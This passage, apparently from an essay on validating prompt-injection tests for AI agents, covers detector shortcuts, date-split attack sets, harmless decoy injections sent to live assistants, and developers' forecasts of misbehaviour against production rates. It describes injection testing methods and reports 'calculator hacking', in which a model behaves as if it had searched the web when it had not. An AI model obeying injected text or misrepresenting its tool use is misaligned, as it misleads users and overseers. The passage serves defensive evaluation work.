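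McHugh could only ask whether these faults mattered. Mahoney and Chan tested this in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (2003) by building a detector so simple that it "could not possibly work". It checked one byte of each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if that byte's value had not appeared in the training data. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the original evaluation detected 40% to 55%.

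Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server, and the same detector caught none of the attacks. Outside connections in the simulated training traffic had come from only 29 addresses, so nearly any new address belonged to an attacker. The real traffic had 24,924 addresses. LERAD, a much more sophisticated detector, fell from 87 detections to 30 at the same number of false alarms. Mahoney and Chan checked the reason for each detection and judged it legitimate for 56% of the detections on the simulated data and 83% on the mixed data.

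The experiment shows that a detector could match the leading systems by exploiting flaws in the simulation. Before it, *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann of the laboratory, had described both the traffic and the attacks as realistic. The mixed data can't show how these detectors would have performed in the field, because the real traffic came from one server three years later, the attacks were still simulated, and the judgements of legitimacy were partly subjective.

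Agent testers can adapt the one-byte detector into a quick check. The wholesaler could see whether a trivial rule, such as flagging any sender with a new domain or any message above a certain length, separates the hostile emails in its test from the ordinary ones. If such a rule works far better in the test than it would on real mail, a filter or model might be using the same clue.

### Three tests of predictive validity

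A tester can check a forecast by dividing the attacks by date. The tester builds the set from attacks known before, say, 1 July 2026, runs it, and records a predicted success rate for each class. Six months later, the tester reproduces the attacks that others have disclosed since then and tries them on the same version of the agent, because the developer may have trained a newer version on those disclosures.

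The tester can count how many of the later attacks fit an existing class and check whether they succeed about as often as predicted. An attack that fits no class reveals a gap in coverage. Even a few attacks can show that a forecast is wrong if it is far off. Suppose the predicted rate is 10% and the tester reproduces 12 later attacks. Two successes would be unremarkable, but if the forecast were correct, five or more would occur less than once in 200 times.

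This comparison is biased because researchers mostly publish attacks that worked. The bias is strongest when the tested agent is the product they attacked, so the tester should use a different agent where possible. Disclosures also don't show how often attacks occur, so by splitting them by date the tester can check success rates and coverage but not field weights.

One can also compare how several agents rank in the test with how they rank in use. This doesn't require forecasting the exact rate, and it is enough for someone who only has to choose between products. But rankings can change with the test. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, 15 of the 78 pairs of models changed order when the ranking used the worse of two entry points instead of tool outputs alone. McHugh quotes an early researcher in word-spotting (detecting chosen words in recorded speech), who found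 that comparisons between techniques changed with the test collection and became stable only when the collection was much larger.

Ranking agents by their incidents in real use requires the number of incidents per attempted attack, because a popular agent will have more incidents even if it is safer. It also requires enough agents, since two rankings of three agents would match by chance one time in six, and two rankings of five agents one time in 120. A company with a single assistant could compare two versions by randomly assigning mailboxes to them. If each version receives 1,000 attempts a month, attack success rates of 1% and 2% would produce about ten and 20 incidents, which is usually enough to identify the worse version. With 100 attempts each, they would produce about one and two, which is too few to compare the versions reliably.

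To check its forecasts without waiting for incidents, the company sends decoys, which are its own harmless injections, to the live assistant from an outside account. It records how many arrive, how many the assistant reads and how many it follows. A decoy might ask the assistant to include a certain code word in its reply or to visit a web page that the company controls. Khodayari and colleagues found that website owners already do something similar when they plant text to expose AI visitors.

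The tester should run the same decoys in the simulated mailbox, so that only the surroundings differ. Suppose the assistant obeys 5% of them in the test and 25 of 200 in live use. The live rate is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 18%, so the test understates how often the live assistant obeys these texts. As a rough correction, the wholesaler could multiply its other test success rates by 2.5, though the ratio may differ between classes. McHugh asked for this kind of calibration, in which artificial data has a known relationship to natural data.

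A decoy can't fully replace a hostile request, because an assistant may add a code word to a reply but refuse to send money to a stranger. The company could make the decoy more realistic by requesting a one-cent payment to an account it owns. Decoys also don't measure how often real attackers try. The company should tell its security team about the decoys, keep real data out of them, and use only mailboxes and services it has permission to test.

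### Developers' forecasts and incidents

Williams and colleagues compared an AI developer's forecasts with later use in detail. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as lying about its tools or producing hateful content, and then measured the rates in ChatGPT after release. They registered their forecasts and scoring rules in advance, but revised the forecasts after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures they compared the forecasts with.

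They also compared two ways of predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. One used their simulated conversations, which came from a representative sample of ordinary traffic. The other used difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected because they had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts therefore resembled an attack set built from past successes. Over three model releases, 13 rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts correctly predicted seven. In three of the six cases that the difficult prompts missed, they had produced no failures with either the old or the new model, so they gave no prediction.

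Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but the worst was wrong by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. On average, forecasts from the simulated conversations were also no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

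To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. Most of the large errors remained, so they were mainly caused by differences between the test environment and the live product, not by changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests the wholesaler should take as much care with its simulated mailbox and payment tool as with its attack texts.

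OpenAI has used results from this method in decisions about releasing models. But none of the 20 categories is prompt injection, and a representative sample of conversations would be an inefficient way to study it. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 conversations after GPT-5.4's release. If one in 100,000 contained an injection, a sample of that size would include only about seven. They suggest oversampling for rare failures and correcting the result afterwards, as the wholesaler does with its five classes.

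Developers' figures for prompt injection are hard to compare even with one another. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known attacks through one entry point and gave it a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. Those scores would correspond to attack success rates of 3.7% and 0.2%. Anthropic's figure of 31.5% is the share of attack attempts that succeeded in 129 browser environments, where the attacker adapted as it went. Google's report on Gemini 3 covers prompt injection in its discussion of mitigations, but neither Google nor Meta included a success rate.

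These are all test scores. Anthropic has also compared versions of its browser agent using an internal attacker that combines techniques known to work, and OpenAI expects its automated search for attacks on its Atlas browser to reduce real-world risk materially. Three web searches found no published comparison of injection test scores with incidents in real use. The searches covered OpenAI's forecasts and production data, OpenAI's injection defences, and Anthropic's injection rates and incidents. This is weak evidence that no comparison exists, because the searches did not cover the full text of system cards (the safety reports developers publish with new models) or any reports from Google, Microsoft or Meta. A useful comparison would need both the number of injection attempts the live agent read and the number that succeeded, and developers could begin to collect these with decoys.
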